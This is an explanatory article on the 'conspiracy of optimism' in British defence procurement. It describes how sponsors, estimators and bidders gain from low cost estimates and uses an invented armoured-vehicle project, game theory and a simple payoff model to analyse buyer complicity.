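# Buyer complicity in low estimates and the "conspiracy of optimism"

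## How a large public project gets approved

Large public projects often cost more and take longer than the people who approved them expected. The usual explanation is that firms bid low to win the contract and recover the money later. Reviews of British defence buying found that people on the buyer's side can also gain from a low figure, because it helps a project win approval. Writers on defence call this shared interest a "conspiracy of optimism", though it needs no secret agreement. Buyer complicity is the buyer's part in it.

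Judging the buyer's part in a low estimate depends on knowing who writes the estimate, who checks it and who uses it to make decisions. British defence is a well-documented case, since the Ministry of Defence has had formal approval stages for decades and began annual reports to Parliament on its major equipment projects in 1984. To illustrate the stages, suppose that the army wants 100 armoured vehicles, which are first estimated at £100m and end up costing £142m. The increase follows the average cost growth in Bernard Gray's *Review of Acquisition for the Secretary of State for Defence* (2009), an independent study that the defence secretary commissioned.

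### Who takes part

The army will use the new vehicle. Its officers know what is wrong with the current ones and advise on what should replace them. The capability sponsor, a central office in the ministry, turns that advice into a written requirement and finds room for it in the long-term equipment plan. Most of its staff are officers on temporary postings from the army, navy and air force, so it makes sense to treat the army and the capability sponsor together as the sponsor, the side that wants the vehicle and makes the case for it.

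A separate delivery organisation, Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), runs the purchase. Its project teams deal with industry, negotiate contracts and oversee the work. As of 2009, DE&S spent around £14bn a year. The bidders are the firms that compete to build the vehicle.

The Investment Approvals Board, a small group of senior officials and officers, decides whether the ministry may spend the money. At the time of Gray's review its members included the finance director general, the chief scientific adviser, the vice chief of the defence staff and the head of DE&S, so the organisation that ran the purchases also helped approve them. Ministers, who rank above the board, endorse the equipment plan as a whole and answer to Parliament for it. The Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, sets the total that defence can spend and has a say in the largest projects.

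### From the idea to Initial Gate

The army's old vehicles break down too often and protect their crews poorly against mines. The capability sponsor writes a requirement for a better vehicle and asks DE&S what it would cost.

A DE&S project team produces the estimate with input from industry, which Gray found to be the usual practice. Nobody has designed the vehicle yet, so the team bases the estimate on the cost of earlier vehicles and on what interested firms tell it. It gives three figures, £85m, £100m and £130m, which are the 10%, 50% and 90% estimates. Each percentage is the chance that the final cost, or outturn, will not exceed the figure.

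If the ministry could run the same project a hundred times with different luck, and the team has judged the risks correctly, about fifty runs would cost more than £100m and about ten more than £130m. The top figure is further from the middle one than the bottom figure is, because more things can raise the cost of a new vehicle than lower it. The project happens only once, and the percentages are only judgements, but the ministry can test them across many projects. About half should finish below their 50% estimates. If nearly all finish above, the figures were too low to be 50% estimates.

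According to the *Major Projects Report 2003* (2004) from the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, the ministry budgeted at the middle figure (the 50% estimate) but gave approval at the upper figure (the 90% estimate), which was the most it was prepared to pay. The gap between them was called the "risk differential", and for the vehicle it is £30m at this stage. Gray described a looser practice, in which the approved ceiling lay anywhere between the most likely cost and roughly a 75% estimate until early 2008, when the ministry made the most likely cost the normal ceiling. "Approved cost" therefore does not mean the same thing in every year's accounts.

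Before the case reaches the board, scrutiny staff at the centre of the ministry read and question it. DE&S also had cost estimators who worked independently of the project teams, although their role had shrunk over the years. The board then makes its first decision, at Initial Gate. Equipment projects above £100m needed the board's approval, while DE&S's investment board could approve those between £20m and £100m. The vehicle is right at the £100m threshold, and the ministry sends it to the senior board.

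The board releases £5m for an assessment phase but does not yet agree to buy any vehicles. The equipment plan lists £100m as the expected cost of the whole project, including the assessment. The army gains a place in the plan, and the firms gain some paid work and the prospect of a large contract. If the £100m is wrong, nobody pays for the error yet, because the ministry has committed only £5m. But the decision matters more than that sum suggests, because the ministry cancelled fewer than 5% of projects after Initial Gate, according to Gray.

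### Competition and Main Gate

Two firms now compete, and DE&S pays each of them for design work and trials. This phase is meant to find expensive problems at the design stage. Smart Acquisition, the 1998 reform programme that led to the gates, recommended spending about 15% of a project's money before the main decision. Projects in Gray's sample actually spent about 5%, and the invented vehicle gets the same share.

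Bidders also have reason to give optimistic estimates. If a firm warns DE&S early on that the vehicle will cost £140m, a rival may offer £110m and become the favourite. Gray described companies worrying about this while the ministry was still sounding out manufacturers, well before anyone signed a contract.

The trials show that the planned engine is too weak for the armour, and the army asks for better radios. The project team revises its estimate, now based partly on the bidders' prices, and the scrutiny staff check it again. The new 10%, 50% and 90% figures are £118m, £127m and £145m. The range has narrowed from £45m to £27m, as it should when a team learns more about a project, but the 50% figure has risen by 27%.

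Main Gate is the main investment decision. The board can approve the project at the new figure, refuse it, or send it back for a cheaper version. In this case it approves, and DE&S signs a contract with the winning firm. The army will get its vehicle, the firm has years of work, and a minister has something to announce. If the estimate is too low, both the ministry and the firm can now lose money. The permanent secretary, the ministry's most senior civil servant, is also personally accountable to Parliament for its spending.

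The two gates came into use in April 1999, according to a minister's answer in *Initial/Main Gate Programmes* in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. On 20 April 2020, the ministry replaced them with the Treasury's government-wide sequence of three documents: a strategic outline case, an outline business case and a full business case. *The UK Ministry of Defence's Adoption of the Government-Wide System*, a commentary from the London defence research institute RUSI, sets out what each must contain. The strategic outline case needs only a "very rough order of magnitude" for cost. The full business case, which comes just before the contract, still requires 10%, 50% and 90% estimates and independent assurance of the costs.

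The board also has a successor, the Investment Approvals Committee. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Accounting Officer System Statement* (2026), the finance director general normally chairs it on the permanent secretary's behalf. On especially expensive, risky or contentious projects, the committee makes recommendations to ministers and the Treasury instead of deciding alone. A project still passes from the people who want the equipment to the people who buy it, and then to the people who approve the spending.

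### Delivery and the bill

During the build, the new engine fails its trials and the firm has to redesign the cooling. The army asks for a change to the turret after production has begun. The ministry, short of cash that year, slows the work down. The last vehicle arrives late, and the total cost comes to £142m.

DE&S and the firm produce the running forecasts in this phase, and the National Audit Office checks the results of the largest projects for Parliament. Who pays for overruns depends partly on the contract. Under a fixed price, the firm should pay for its own mistakes, such as the cooling, but it may charge for the turret because the army changed its order. Gray said it can be hard to tell whether such a charge covers only the change or also unrelated overspending. Sometimes the two sides share the loss. On the Astute submarine and the Nimrod patrol aircraft, the National Audit Office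 put the overruns in 2003 at £1,541m for the ministry and £1,050m for the contractor, BAE Systems.

The ministry's share comes out of a defence budget that is more or less fixed each year, so other spending has to give way. In Gray's account, the ministry usually responded by delaying projects. Delay adds cost because project teams and factory overheads have to be funded for longer, and the army has to keep its old vehicles running in the meantime. Taxpayers pay for all of this. The officers and officials who argued for the £100m figure mostly avoid the consequences because, as Smith (2022) observes in *Defence Acquisition and Procurement*, such people will usually have moved to other jobs before they are proved wrong.

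### One outturn, several overruns

An overrun is the amount by which the final cost exceeds an earlier estimate, so its size depends on which estimate is used. For the vehicle, at least four estimates could serve as the baseline.

| Baseline | Estimate | £142m outturn compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Gate, 50% estimate | £100m | 42% over |
| Initial Gate, 90% estimate | £130m | 9% over |
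| Main Gate, 50% estimate | £127m | 12% over |
| Main Gate, 90% estimate | £145m | 2% under |

The arithmetic is correct in every row. The project cost 42% more than the DE&S project team first estimated, but a minister could still truthfully say that it came in below its approved limit.

Published audits generally used the later baseline, the budget approved at Main Gate. The National Audit Office's *Major Projects Report 2005* (2005) compared 19 large projects with the budgets the ministry approved at that point and found them £2.7bn over, or around 10%. This is a fair way to judge how well DE&S and its contractors carried out the build, but it leaves out growth before Main Gate, which accounts for £27m of the invented vehicle's £42m growth.

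Outsiders could seldom do the other calculation. Before the main investment decision, the ministry classified its forecasts of what a project would cost to build and disclosed them only to the Committee of Public Accounts, the parliamentary committee that examines government spending. The National Audit Office's *The Major Projects Report 2010* (2010) explains that publication would have limited the ministry's room to make trade-offs and get good commercial terms. This is sensible, because a bidder who knows that the customer expects to pay £100m has little reason to offer £90m. The secrecy also means that the first figure the public sees for the vehicle is £127m.

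Changes in quantity can also distort the comparison. If the army accepted 90 vehicles instead of 100 and the cost fell in proportion, the bill would drop to about £128m and the overrun against Main Gate would almost disappear, although each vehicle would still cost 42% more than the first estimate. In practice the cost would fall by less, since the design work costs the same for 90 as for 100. The ministry did make such cuts. In the 2005 figures, reducing the Nimrod order from 18 aircraft to 12 took £165m off that project's forecast. Gray used cost per unit to avoid this problem, and he also adjusted for changed requirements.

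The earlier baseline matters more for the question of buyer complicity because the Initial Gate figure gets a project started. It is also less reliable, since the team made it before anyone had a design, and even an honest estimate can grow by 27% when trials reveal a weak engine. The 42% therefore shows how much room there was for a low estimate to pass, but it does not show that anyone deliberately lowered the first figure.

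In hindsight, that figure seems to have hurt the ministry, which paid more than it had planned, took the difference from other projects, and had to explain the result to Parliament while the army waited for its vehicles. But the ministry's estimators, scrutiny staff and senior board could have insisted on a higher figure at the start, so why would it welcome a low one?

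## What "conspiracy of optimism" means

Writers on British defence who use the phrase "conspiracy of optimism" agree that the buyer's side takes part in it, but they disagree about whether anyone there has to know that the estimate is too low. A long run of low estimates is strong evidence of a conspiracy if nobody has to know, but if someone must, only evidence of what people knew can prove it.

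### Where the phrase comes from

An early use of the phrase is the title of the historian Paul Hirt's University of Arizona dissertation, *A conspiracy of optimism* (1991), on how the US government managed its national forests after 1945. The Forest Service had to supply timber and also preserve the forests, and it decided that more intensive management would let it do both. In the book that followed, Hirt's *A Conspiracy of Optimism* (1994), the phrase describes how this belief hid the damage from heavy logging for a few decades. The High Country News review, *Conspiracy of Optimism*, mentions the managers' confidence in their own talents and technology, and says Hirt also blamed the public. According to Publishers Weekly's *A Conspiracy of Optimism*, he attributed the agency's preference for timber partly to professional bias.

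Hirt wrote about forestry policy, where there was no contract to win or estimate to lower. But as in defence, a hopeful forecast let an organisation avoid choosing between two things it wanted. In Smith's military example, one group wants an armoured vehicle light enough to travel by air, and another wants it heavily protected. An open argument could lose the project its place in the budget, so both groups assume that technology will eventually resolve the conflict.

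It is unclear whether British writers took the phrase from Hirt or coined it again. Scientists at the ministry's own research laboratory were using it by 2008, when Gardener and Moffat's *Changing behaviours in defence acquisition* named it as an important factor in how many projects begin. They built a theory of it from workshops and game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people choose, and then tested it experimentally. The work was part of an effort to change behaviour in defence buying that involved the ministry and many of its contractors, so the organisations accused of the practice were by then studying it under that name. Gardener and Moffat also cite a paragraph from the House of Commons Defence Committee's 2003–04 report on procurement, which suggests that Parliament was already discussing the problem, though perhaps in other words.

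The phrase later became attached to Gray's review. In his speech *MOD/Industry Workshop* (2011), Peter Luff, then minister for defence equipment, listed a "Conspiracy of Optimism" among the things Gray had written about and said that it involved politicians, the civil service, the military and industry. An undated politics.co.uk story, *Defence's 'conspiracy of optimism' targeted*, covered a think-tank report that made the same accusation and complained, in Gray's terms, of "over-ordering" and "under-costing". But Gray makes the argument without the phrase, both in his executive summary and in his account of why the armed services understate costs.

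American writers also use the phrase. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) applies it to US weapons programmes and describes the bias behind it as often unintentional. The Potomac Institute's *Why Can't We Get Acquisitions Right?*, on defence and intelligence systems, uses "conspiracy of hope" instead.

### Smith's definition and Currie's

Smith writes that the conspiracy of optimism "does not require any conspiracy". Each party has its own reason to make a project look cheap and easy. A politician wants to announce it, the military want the weapon, civil servants have a budget to spend and the firm wants the contract. Smith calls the result "motivated beliefs", meaning that people believe what suits them. Their interests affect what evidence they collect, how they weigh it and what they remember of earlier projects. If everyone in a meeting has a reason to believe that an armoured vehicle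 will cost £100m, each of them can also be reassured by the others' confidence, and they may all propose the figure sincerely.

Lord Currie, whom the ministry had asked to review its rules for contracts awarded without competition, used the word "entryism" in *Review of Single Source Pricing Regulations* (2011) for projects that enter the budget on false figures. In politics, the word usually means joining a party in order to change it from inside. Currie defines it as "deliberate underestimation" of cost and time, together with overstated performance, by both the ministry and industry. They do this to get projects started and keep them going, "in the knowledge that they are unlikely to be terminated" when the truth comes out.

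Currie was writing about contracts with only one supplier, where the firm had no rival to undercut. A low figure then mainly helps to persuade the approver, and the sponsor wants it as much as the firm does.

| | Smith | Currie |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Conspiracy of optimism | Entryism |
| Why the estimate is low | Each party's interests affect what it believes | Ministry and industry understate the cost on purpose |
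| Must anyone know it is low? | No | Yes, on both sides |
| Evidence for | Estimates that prove too low on project after project, and by more when the estimators have more to gain | A higher figure that people held at the time and left out, or an instruction to lower one |
| Evidence against | Equally low estimates from people with nothing to gain | Private records in which the people involved believed the figure |

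The 42% growth in the invented vehicle's cost fits both definitions, and so would the same growth across forty real projects. Cancellations after Initial Gate are rare, so officials could safely have counted on a project surviving, but this does not show that any of them did. Currie states entryism as a fact in his definition and in an earlier passage on renegotiated contracts, without naming a project where it happened.

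Documents could settle the matter in a particular case, but anyone who knowingly lowers a figure has good reason not to write that down, so a lack of such documents is only weak evidence that everyone was sincere. Smith's version is easier to support with statistics and harder to disprove, because almost any sincere official could be holding a motivated belief. It is useful to compare the official estimate with an independent one, made by people who gain nothing from approval. If they also expected the vehicle to cost £100m, the extra £42m was probably hard to foresee and can be explained without appealing to anyone's interests.

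The two definitions are easy to confuse because the terms are not used consistently. Smith (2012), in the lecture *Military Economics*, repeated Currie's definition almost word for word, including "deliberate", but called it "optimism bias". That term normally refers to a sincere tendency to expect lower costs and better results than experience supports. The UK government's *The Drivers of Defence Cost Inflation* lists optimism bias as a cause of cost growth, and a reader who learned the term from Smith's lecture would take that as an accusation of deceit. The National Audit Office's *Over-optimism in government projects* (2013) is clearer because it refers to over-optimism "whether unconscious or deliberate".

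It makes sense to use "conspiracy of optimism" in a similarly broad way, for cases where buyer and bidder each gain from a low estimate and neither corrects it. This covers both the sincere meeting Smith describes and the knowing one Currie describes. The National Audit Office's *Adequacy of Budget for Demonstration & Manufacture Phase* (2013), a diagram of what affects a defence project's budget, fits this usage. It has separate entries for the ministry's optimism and industry's, and also lists firms' "must win" attitude and their willingness to accept an unrealistic contract.

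### Buyer complicity

A buyer is complicit in a low estimate when it gains from the low figure, has or could get a better one, and does not act on the better figure. A figure is better if the evidence available at the time supports it more strongly. The final cost does not show which figure was better, because a sound estimate can still turn out wrong.

For example, suppose the DE&S project team estimated the vehicle at £100m and the ministry's independent estimators put it at £125m. The army gains from the lower figure because it helps the vehicle into the equipment plan, and the ministry has the better figure on file. If the case goes to the board with only the £100m figure, all three conditions hold. Leaving out the £125m would be carelessness if nobody on the buyer's side stood to gain, and the ministry would be unlucky if no better estimate was available. If the board sees both figures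 and hears the argument for each, the sponsor has acted on the better one, even if the board then prefers the lower.

The buyer is an organisation, so different people in it can meet different conditions for complicity. The army may gain from a low estimate, the estimators may know it is too low, and a project team may write the case without discussing the number with either. The ministry is then complicit even though no single official has done anything very wrong. This fits Gray's view that the fault lay in incentives that led "principled individuals" to act against the interest of the ministry as a whole.

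Complicity also comes in degrees. In the mildest form, nobody realises that the estimate is low, although the buyer could have found out. Currie found that DE&S held very little data for comparing costs across projects, which makes this kind of ignorance easy. Over a decade, the ministry had also cut its cost analysts from around 500 to a low of about 270, which left fewer people to produce a better figure. According to Currie, it did this to save on running costs, so the cut is not evidence that anyone wanted to avoid bad news. If the ministry had no practical way to get a better figure, the second condition fails and there was no complicity.

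A worse degree is to suspect that the figure is low and not ask about it. In his 2012 lecture, Smith says that big projects almost never get the recommended 15% spending on early trials, because neither the military nor industry gains from exposing difficulties before approval. Gray instead attributes the shortfall to pressure on each year's cash, which squeezed out work that would have reduced risk. Both explanations can be true, but Gray's means that low spending on trials does not by itself prove that anyone was avoiding the answer.

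Buyers can also hint at an acceptable figure, so that estimators learn which number would be welcome without anyone asking for a false estimate. Gray heard that sponsors pressed DE&S teams for an "acceptable" cost, and that a team leader who resisted risked a reputation for being obstructive. For an officer from the same service as the sponsor, that could end his career prospects. Gray called this evidence anecdotal, and such pressure seldom leaves a written record.

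Complicity is most serious when the buyer sets aside a better estimate it already has. Gray reported that independent cost estimates sometimes existed but that the ministry had not used them in planning its equipment programme. Currie found past cases in which it had ignored advice from its own cost analysts. These findings are stronger evidence than the talk of pressure, because someone had written the better advice down. An official can still have a sound reason to reject a higher estimate, for example if it assumed an engine that the army no longer wanted. The test is whether the official gave a reason at the time and would have rejected a lower estimate on the same grounds.

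### How it differs from bias and from crime

Optimism bias is an error of judgement that people can make even when they gain nothing from it. A couple planning their own kitchen can expect it to cost half of what it does, although the mistake hurts only them. Optimism bias can explain why an estimate is low, while buyer complicity is the buyer's failure to act on a low estimate that benefits it. The two often occur together, and an organisation can be complicit in an error that all its staff made honestly.

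Strategic misrepresentation is deliberately understating costs or overstating benefits to win approval. It can happen without buyer complicity, as when a firm hides its true costs and the ministry could not reasonably have discovered them. An official who never asks can be complicit without misrepresenting anything, because they have stated nothing false. Both occur when a sponsor has the £125m estimate but knowingly gives the board a figure of £100m. Currie's entryism is strategic misrepresentation by both the buyer and the firm.

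Bid-rigging is a secret agreement among firms that should be competing, for example over whose turn it is to win. It usually raises the price at the buyer's expense, whereas a conspiracy of optimism keeps the first price down and the buyer's side welcomes it. Bribery requires a payment or favour in return for a decision, but a complicit official may gain nothing personally beyond a successful posting, and the main gain may go to the army, which gets its vehicle. Police and auditors looking for secret meetings or unexplained money would find nothing in most of the cases Smith or Gray had in mind, so rules against bid-rigging and bribery do little about low estimates.

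### Hard cases

The most common hard case, and the one on which Smith and Currie differ most, is an official who honestly believes the low figure and so does not look for a better one. On Currie's definition she has done nothing. On the definition of buyer complicity, the answer depends on whether a better figure was within her reach and whether checking was part of the ministry's job, as it normally is. Her likely response to a higher estimate also matters. If she would have sent a £140m estimate back for rechecking but accepted £100m after one reading, her belief is sincere but her checking has been one-sided. The ministry is then complicit in the mildest degree, while she may deserve very little blame.

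Another official doubts the £100m but has no better figure. Doubt alone does not make her complicit. She can ask for an independent estimate, and if the analysts are too busy to produce one, she can tell the board. Even without a better central number, she can question the range around it. If she thinks the project team has missed some of the risk, she can argue that the 90% estimate should be £160m rather than £130m. The wider range would show approvers that the team knows less than it seemed to. If she does none of this because the project is popular, she is choosing not to ask about an estimate she doubts.

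A third official tells the bidders that the budget is £100m, and every bid comes in just below it. This can be proper, because a buyer with a fixed sum may want to know how good a vehicle it can get for the money, and naming the budget stops firms from designing something it cannot afford. But the bids then contain almost no information about cost. The firms would bid about £100m if the real cost were £95m, and they might well do the same if it were £140m and they hoped to recover the difference later. Two firms that bid £98m and £99m may simply be repeating the official's figure, even though their bids look like separate confirmations of the estimate.

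In evidence recorded in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Defence Equipment and Support* (2023), Francis Tusa, editor of *Defence Analysis*, gave an example from the firm's side. He recalled a BAE Systems briefing in 2000 about two aircraft carriers, which the company had told the ministry it could build for £2.8bn. When someone asked whether that was possible, the answer was that it was "absolutely impossible", and that the company had agreed because this was what the customer wanted to hear. This is one man's recollection after 23 years, and it does not establish what the ministry knew. Tusa also accused the navy of "de facto entryism" over the Type 31 frigate, which it wanted for £250m. He thought decades of frigate prices showed this was unachievable, and he expected a cost of between £400m and £500m.

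The case depends on how the official treats the bids. If he compares them with an independent estimate, and is prepared to accept a simpler vehicle when the two disagree, he has used the budget as a limit on the design. If he keeps the full specification and presents the matching bids to the board as proof that £100m is enough, he has treated bids that repeat his own hint as evidence of the cost.

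The last official knows that the vehicle will cost about £140m and approves it anyway, because soldiers are dying in the old ones. Urgency can be an excellent reason to spend £140m, but it doesn't justify recording the cost as £100m. If he records the higher figure and approves the project at that price, he is not complicit in a low estimate. Britain's fast-track purchases for operations in Afghanistan suggest that buyers can move quickly and still record honest estimates. According to Gray, these purchases broadly met their budgets and deadlines because buyers settled for equipment that did the immediate job.

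The difficulty comes when the honest figure would stop the project. Gray says the armed services feel a moral obligation to ask for the best equipment because they send people into danger with it. An approver who feels the same might let the £100m stand because he expects the board's senior members or the Treasury to refuse £140m. All three conditions hold and he has set aside a better figure, so this is the most serious degree of buyer complicity, even though he did it to save lives. The missing £40m will come out of some other project, which may protect other soldiers, without the people responsible for choosing between the two knowing that they were making that choice.

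## Why officials gain from a low estimate

The argument for buyer complicity rests on five claims about ordinary officials, not on those with unusually good motives, such as one who hides a £140m cost to protect soldiers. The claims are that projects compete for too little money, that a true figure risks refusal, that the ministry rarely cancels a project it has approved, that the overrun appears after the officials who proposed the figure have changed jobs, and that somebody else pays for it. If all five are true, a sponsor gains by giving a low figure, and sponsors who give true ones lose money to those who don't.

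### Too many projects for the money

Gray began by noting that the armed services can always think of useful things to buy. He suggested, "for argument's sake", that any military's ambitions exceed its funds by 25%. The 25% is a guess, but the ministry's plans support the general point. Planned spending on new equipment rose from £142bn in the 2005 plan to £235bn in the 2009 plan. The rise was 13% for the years up to 2020 and 63% for the 2020s. Some of the later growth came from new nuclear submarines, for which ministers had promised separate funding. But the plan grew most after its tenth year, where the ministry set no formal cost targets.

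Gray thought more money would not solve the problem, because each service had further projects ready and would bid for any increase until the plan was overfull again. He pointed to the United States, which spent over 4% of a huge national income on defence and still could not afford everything its forces wanted. This is a good reply to anyone who blames the size of the budget, but it also means that the services partly cause the shortage themselves. Ministers would ease it at no extra cost if they decided firmly what Britain could do without.

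In Gray's account, the armed services had more reason to keep quiet about each other's low estimates than to challenge them, even though they were competing. The head of each service sat on the Defence Board, the ministry's most senior committee, and had something close to a veto over any project. If the army said its armoured vehicle would cost £100m and the navy's engineers suspected £140m, a navy chief who objected could expect the army to oppose his frigate project. All the services did better if nobody used the veto and each got at least its key projects.

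### Why no service holds back

Gray called the services' position "a classic Game Theory problem", in which a service that shows restraint only helps the others. The best-known problem of this kind is the prisoner's dilemma, in which police hold two suspects in separate rooms. Each suspect gets a lighter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray, although they would be better off if both stayed silent.

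The table applies this to the army and the navy, using invented scores where higher is better. If both give their true costs, each gets a modest programme that arrives on time and scores 3. If both understate their costs, the ministry approves more than it can pay for and has to slow everything down, so each scores 2. If only one understates its costs, it fits more projects into the plan and scores 4, while the other loses places and scores 1.

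| | Navy gives true costs | Navy gives low costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Army gives true costs** | Army 3, navy 3 | Army 1, navy 4 |
| **Army gives low costs** | Army 4, navy 1 | Army 2, navy 2 |

If the army expects the navy to be truthful, it scores 4 by submitting low costs and 3 by submitting true ones. If it expects the navy to submit low costs, it scores 2 with low costs and 1 with true ones. Submitting low costs is better in both cases, which makes it a "dominant strategy", the term Gray used for overbidding. The navy faces the same choice, so both score 2 when they could have scored 3 by both being truthful. With the air force included, any one of three services can break an agreement to be honest.

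Only the order of the scores matters, and part of that order is uncertain. Gray plainly thought that a service does worse by holding back alone than by overbidding with the rest. He also thought the result was poor for the ministry as a whole, but that doesn't mean it was poor for each service. The army might prefer a crowded plan in which all its projects survive, slowly, to a short plan that arrives on time. In that case the overfull plan would be a problem for taxpayers, but the army would face no dilemma and have no reason to want an agreement. However, Gray estimated that delay cost the ministry between £900m and £2.2bn a year, at a time when it spent about £6bn a year on new equipment. The services would have had more equipment without that waste. But the waste is spread over many projects and is easy to overlook, whereas an officer knows exactly which project he failed to get into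 the plan.

The services play this prisoner's dilemma every year, and repetition can make cooperation possible. Gardener and Moffat cite Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Co-operation*, which argues that players who expect to meet again can keep each other honest by answering a betrayal in the next round. That works if they discover the betrayal fairly soon, but the ministry's ten biggest projects were forecast to take an average of 16.4 years from Initial Gate to entry into service. If the army's vehicle goes over budget in its ninth year, the navy cannot tell whether the army understated the cost or the engine was harder to build than anyone expected. By then, the admirals who cooperated have probably retired.

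If Gardener and Moffat were right to treat the problem as a game, training individual officials to be more realistic will not do much, because an army official who gives a realistic estimate loses money to the navy. An experiment like theirs can show that people respond to payoffs like those in the table, but not that the ministry's real payoffs have the same structure. What people in the ministry told Gray is better evidence on that point. A later book chapter, *Defence Acquisition*, describes heavy spending on commercial skills and extensive governance reforms meant to deal with optimism. It concludes that Gardener and Moffat's opening question, why so many defence contracts fail on performance, time and cost, still needs an answer.

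Someone with authority over all the players could impose the better outcome. The 1998 defence review created the office that became the capability sponsor partly to do this, by choosing equipment for the forces as a whole. But the office lacked the independence to succeed. According to Gray, seniors in the individual services largely decided its officers' promotions, and his interviewees confirmed that the services told them what to fight for. The head of the office, a three-star officer, took his plan to a board full of four-star officers. By Gray's rough count, those who could oppose him had 25 stars between them to his three.

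The ministry is reorganising again, so the ranks and committees of 2009 are a poor guide to who can overrule whom today. RUSI's *Reforming Defence* gives May 2027 as the date when the new arrangements should become business as usual. A stronger centre would weaken this part of the argument, though the services would still be competing for one defence budget.

### Refusal, cancellation and blame

A low estimate helps officials only if approvers might reject an accurate one. Gray said a project presented at its true cost "might be thought too expensive to have at all", but another of his criticisms gives some reason to doubt this. He complained that approvers considered each project by itself and asked whether the forces would be better off with the equipment. The answer is nearly always yes, so an approver who thinks this way might accept the vehicle at £140m as readily as at £100m.

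The extra £40m probably matters more before the board meets, when planners have to fit the vehicle into the equipment plan beside everything else the army wants, and have to drop something to cover the extra cost. So the refusal a sponsor fears may come mostly from its own side, in a planning meeting, and would not appear in any list of projects the board turned down. This makes the claim plausible but very hard to check.

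A sponsor can even get a low figure without understating the cost of anything. Gray described projects that entered the plan with a simplified capability, which the sponsor then improved. The army could accurately estimate £100m for a vehicle with basic radios and thin armour, then ask for better radios and armour after approval. Gray adjusted his cost figures for changed requirements, so they probably exclude much of this cost growth.

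The claim that approved projects survive has the strongest statistical support. The ministry had cancelled one of the 40 projects that had passed Initial Gate since April 2004, and fewer than 5% of the 165 that had been active since then. Gray thought that by the time a project was approved, MPs with factories in their constituencies, the business department and the firms would all support it, so the ministry would no longer have sole control over whether to cancel it.

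But these figures come from a lenient period. By Gray's account, the ministry mainly pruned its plans during defence reviews, and it had not held a full one since 1998. An officer planning a 16-year project should expect at least one review before the end. The 40 newer projects were also no more than five years old, so some may have met trouble later. And the ministry sometimes buys fewer vehicles instead of cancelling, so the sponsor gets less than it wanted. Gray also noted that most projects met needs set out in defence policy, so they may have survived because the forces needed them, though the reason makes no difference to a sponsor choosing a figure.

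Few officials are still in the same job when an overrun appears. Gray wanted team leaders to stay for at least four years, which he called a "double tour", which implies that a normal posting lasted about two. Smith, citing J. Ronald Fox's history of American reforms, gives an average tenure of eighteen months for the senior political appointees who oversee US defence buying. Rotation protects officials from blame, but the reward for a low figure comes from the service, whose senior people will remember who got the vehicle into the plan.

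The army itself does not rotate, so in principle it could acquire a bad name for its estimates. In practice the bad name seems to belong to defence as a whole. Gray found that the Treasury regarded the ministry's spending plans as always understated, whichever service had supplied the figures. Because the services share this reputation, no single service has much reason to protect it. The European Defence Agency's *Defence equipment cost inflation in Europe* argues that most of the other countries it covers need to address both the incentives behind optimism and a lack of responsibility for managing costs.

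The army also gains if the ministry spreads the vehicle's £40m overrun evenly across the three services, because it then pays about £13m of the overrun and gets the whole benefit of the vehicle. The UK government's review of defence inflation describes how this can happen in the annual budget round, when the ministry moves money from projects it has not yet committed to towards those it has. A careful team with an accurate estimate and no signed contract can lose its money to a team that underestimated, and learns from this to underestimate next time. If the ministry always took the £40m from other army projects, the army as a whole would gain much less, but the officers who wanted the vehicle would still gain at the expense of other army officers.

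### When a low figure pays

The five claims fit into a short calculation. Let V be the project's value to the sponsor, h the chance of approval with an honest figure, and l the chance with a low one. If the ministry approves the project on a low figure, it cancels with probability c when the true cost comes out, and the sponsor then suffers a penalty K in embarrassment or lost credit. For simplicity, assume that the ministry never cancels a project approved on an honest figure.

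An honest sponsor gets the project with chance h, so on average it can expect

h × V

A sponsor with a low figure gets approval with chance l. After that it keeps the project with chance 1 − c, or loses it and pays the penalty with chance c, which gives

l × [(1 − c) × V − c × K]

The low figure pays when the second amount is larger than the first. Dividing both by l × V and collecting the terms with c on one side gives the condition

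c < (1 − h/l) / (1 + K/V)

Suppose h is 30%, l is 80% and K is half of V. The threshold is then (1 − 0.375)/1.5, or about 42%, so the army does better with a low figure unless the ministry cancels more than that share of the projects it approved on low figures. If the project is worth 100 points to the army, an honest estimate is worth 30 points on average, while a low one is worth 74 at a 5% chance of cancellation.

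These inputs are guesses, and the result depends on them.

| Approval chance, honest figure | Approval chance, low figure | Penalty for cancellation | Low figure pays while the cancellation chance is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | Half the project's value | 42% |
| 30% | 80% | Twice the project's value | 21% |
| 60% | 80% | Half the project's value | 17% |
| 75% | 80% | Half the project's value | 4% |

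In the bottom row, approvers hardly care about the price, and the incentive to give a low estimate nearly vanishes. With a 5% chance of cancellation and the other inputs as before, an honest figure would need a 74% chance of approval to match a low one. So uncertainty about how often a true figure leads to refusal matters more than any uncertainty about cancellation. A higher penalty does little when the ministry hardly ever imposes it. If an honest figure has a 30% chance of approval and a low one has an 80% chance, with a 5% chance of cancellation, the penalty would have to exceed 11.5 times the value of the project for honesty to be the better choice.

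The formula leaves out the harm an overrun does when the project survives. Gray acknowledged that a sponsor could face criticism and a late delivery. With the first set of inputs and a 5% chance of cancellation, these harms would have to reduce the vehicle's value to the army by about 58% before the army stopped gaining from the low estimate. A very late vehicle might well lose that much value, especially if the war it was meant for had ended. But other projects' overruns would probably delay an honestly priced vehicle too, so the army cannot count on an honest estimate to avoid the loss.

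The calculation also leaves out conscience. Gray thought that most of the people involved were principled, and a principled officer would lose a great deal of self-respect by putting forward a figure he knew to be false. He would lose none if he believed it, and if, as Smith argues, people tend to believe what suits them, many officials never face the choice as the formula presents it. In a 2022 document, the UK government maintained that there was "no evidence" of strategic misrepresentation in the ministry. The calculation is compatible with that claim, because it shows what a sponsor would gain from a low figure, not what any official intended. The same document also reports an argument, made in some academic studies, that the services can rationally favour low-cost bids because the ministry is less likely to cut projects once they are in the programme.

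### Why approvers cannot just add 40%

Approvers know that estimates tend to be low, so they might correct for it. If vehicles usually cost about 40% more than the first estimate, the board could add 40% to every figure and base its decision on the result.

Suppose three sponsors each want a vehicle that will cost £140m. One gives an honest estimate, one a low estimate and one a very low estimate.

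| Sponsor's figure | Figure after a 40% mark-up |
|---|---|
| £140m | £196m |
| £100m | £140m |
| £70m | £98m |

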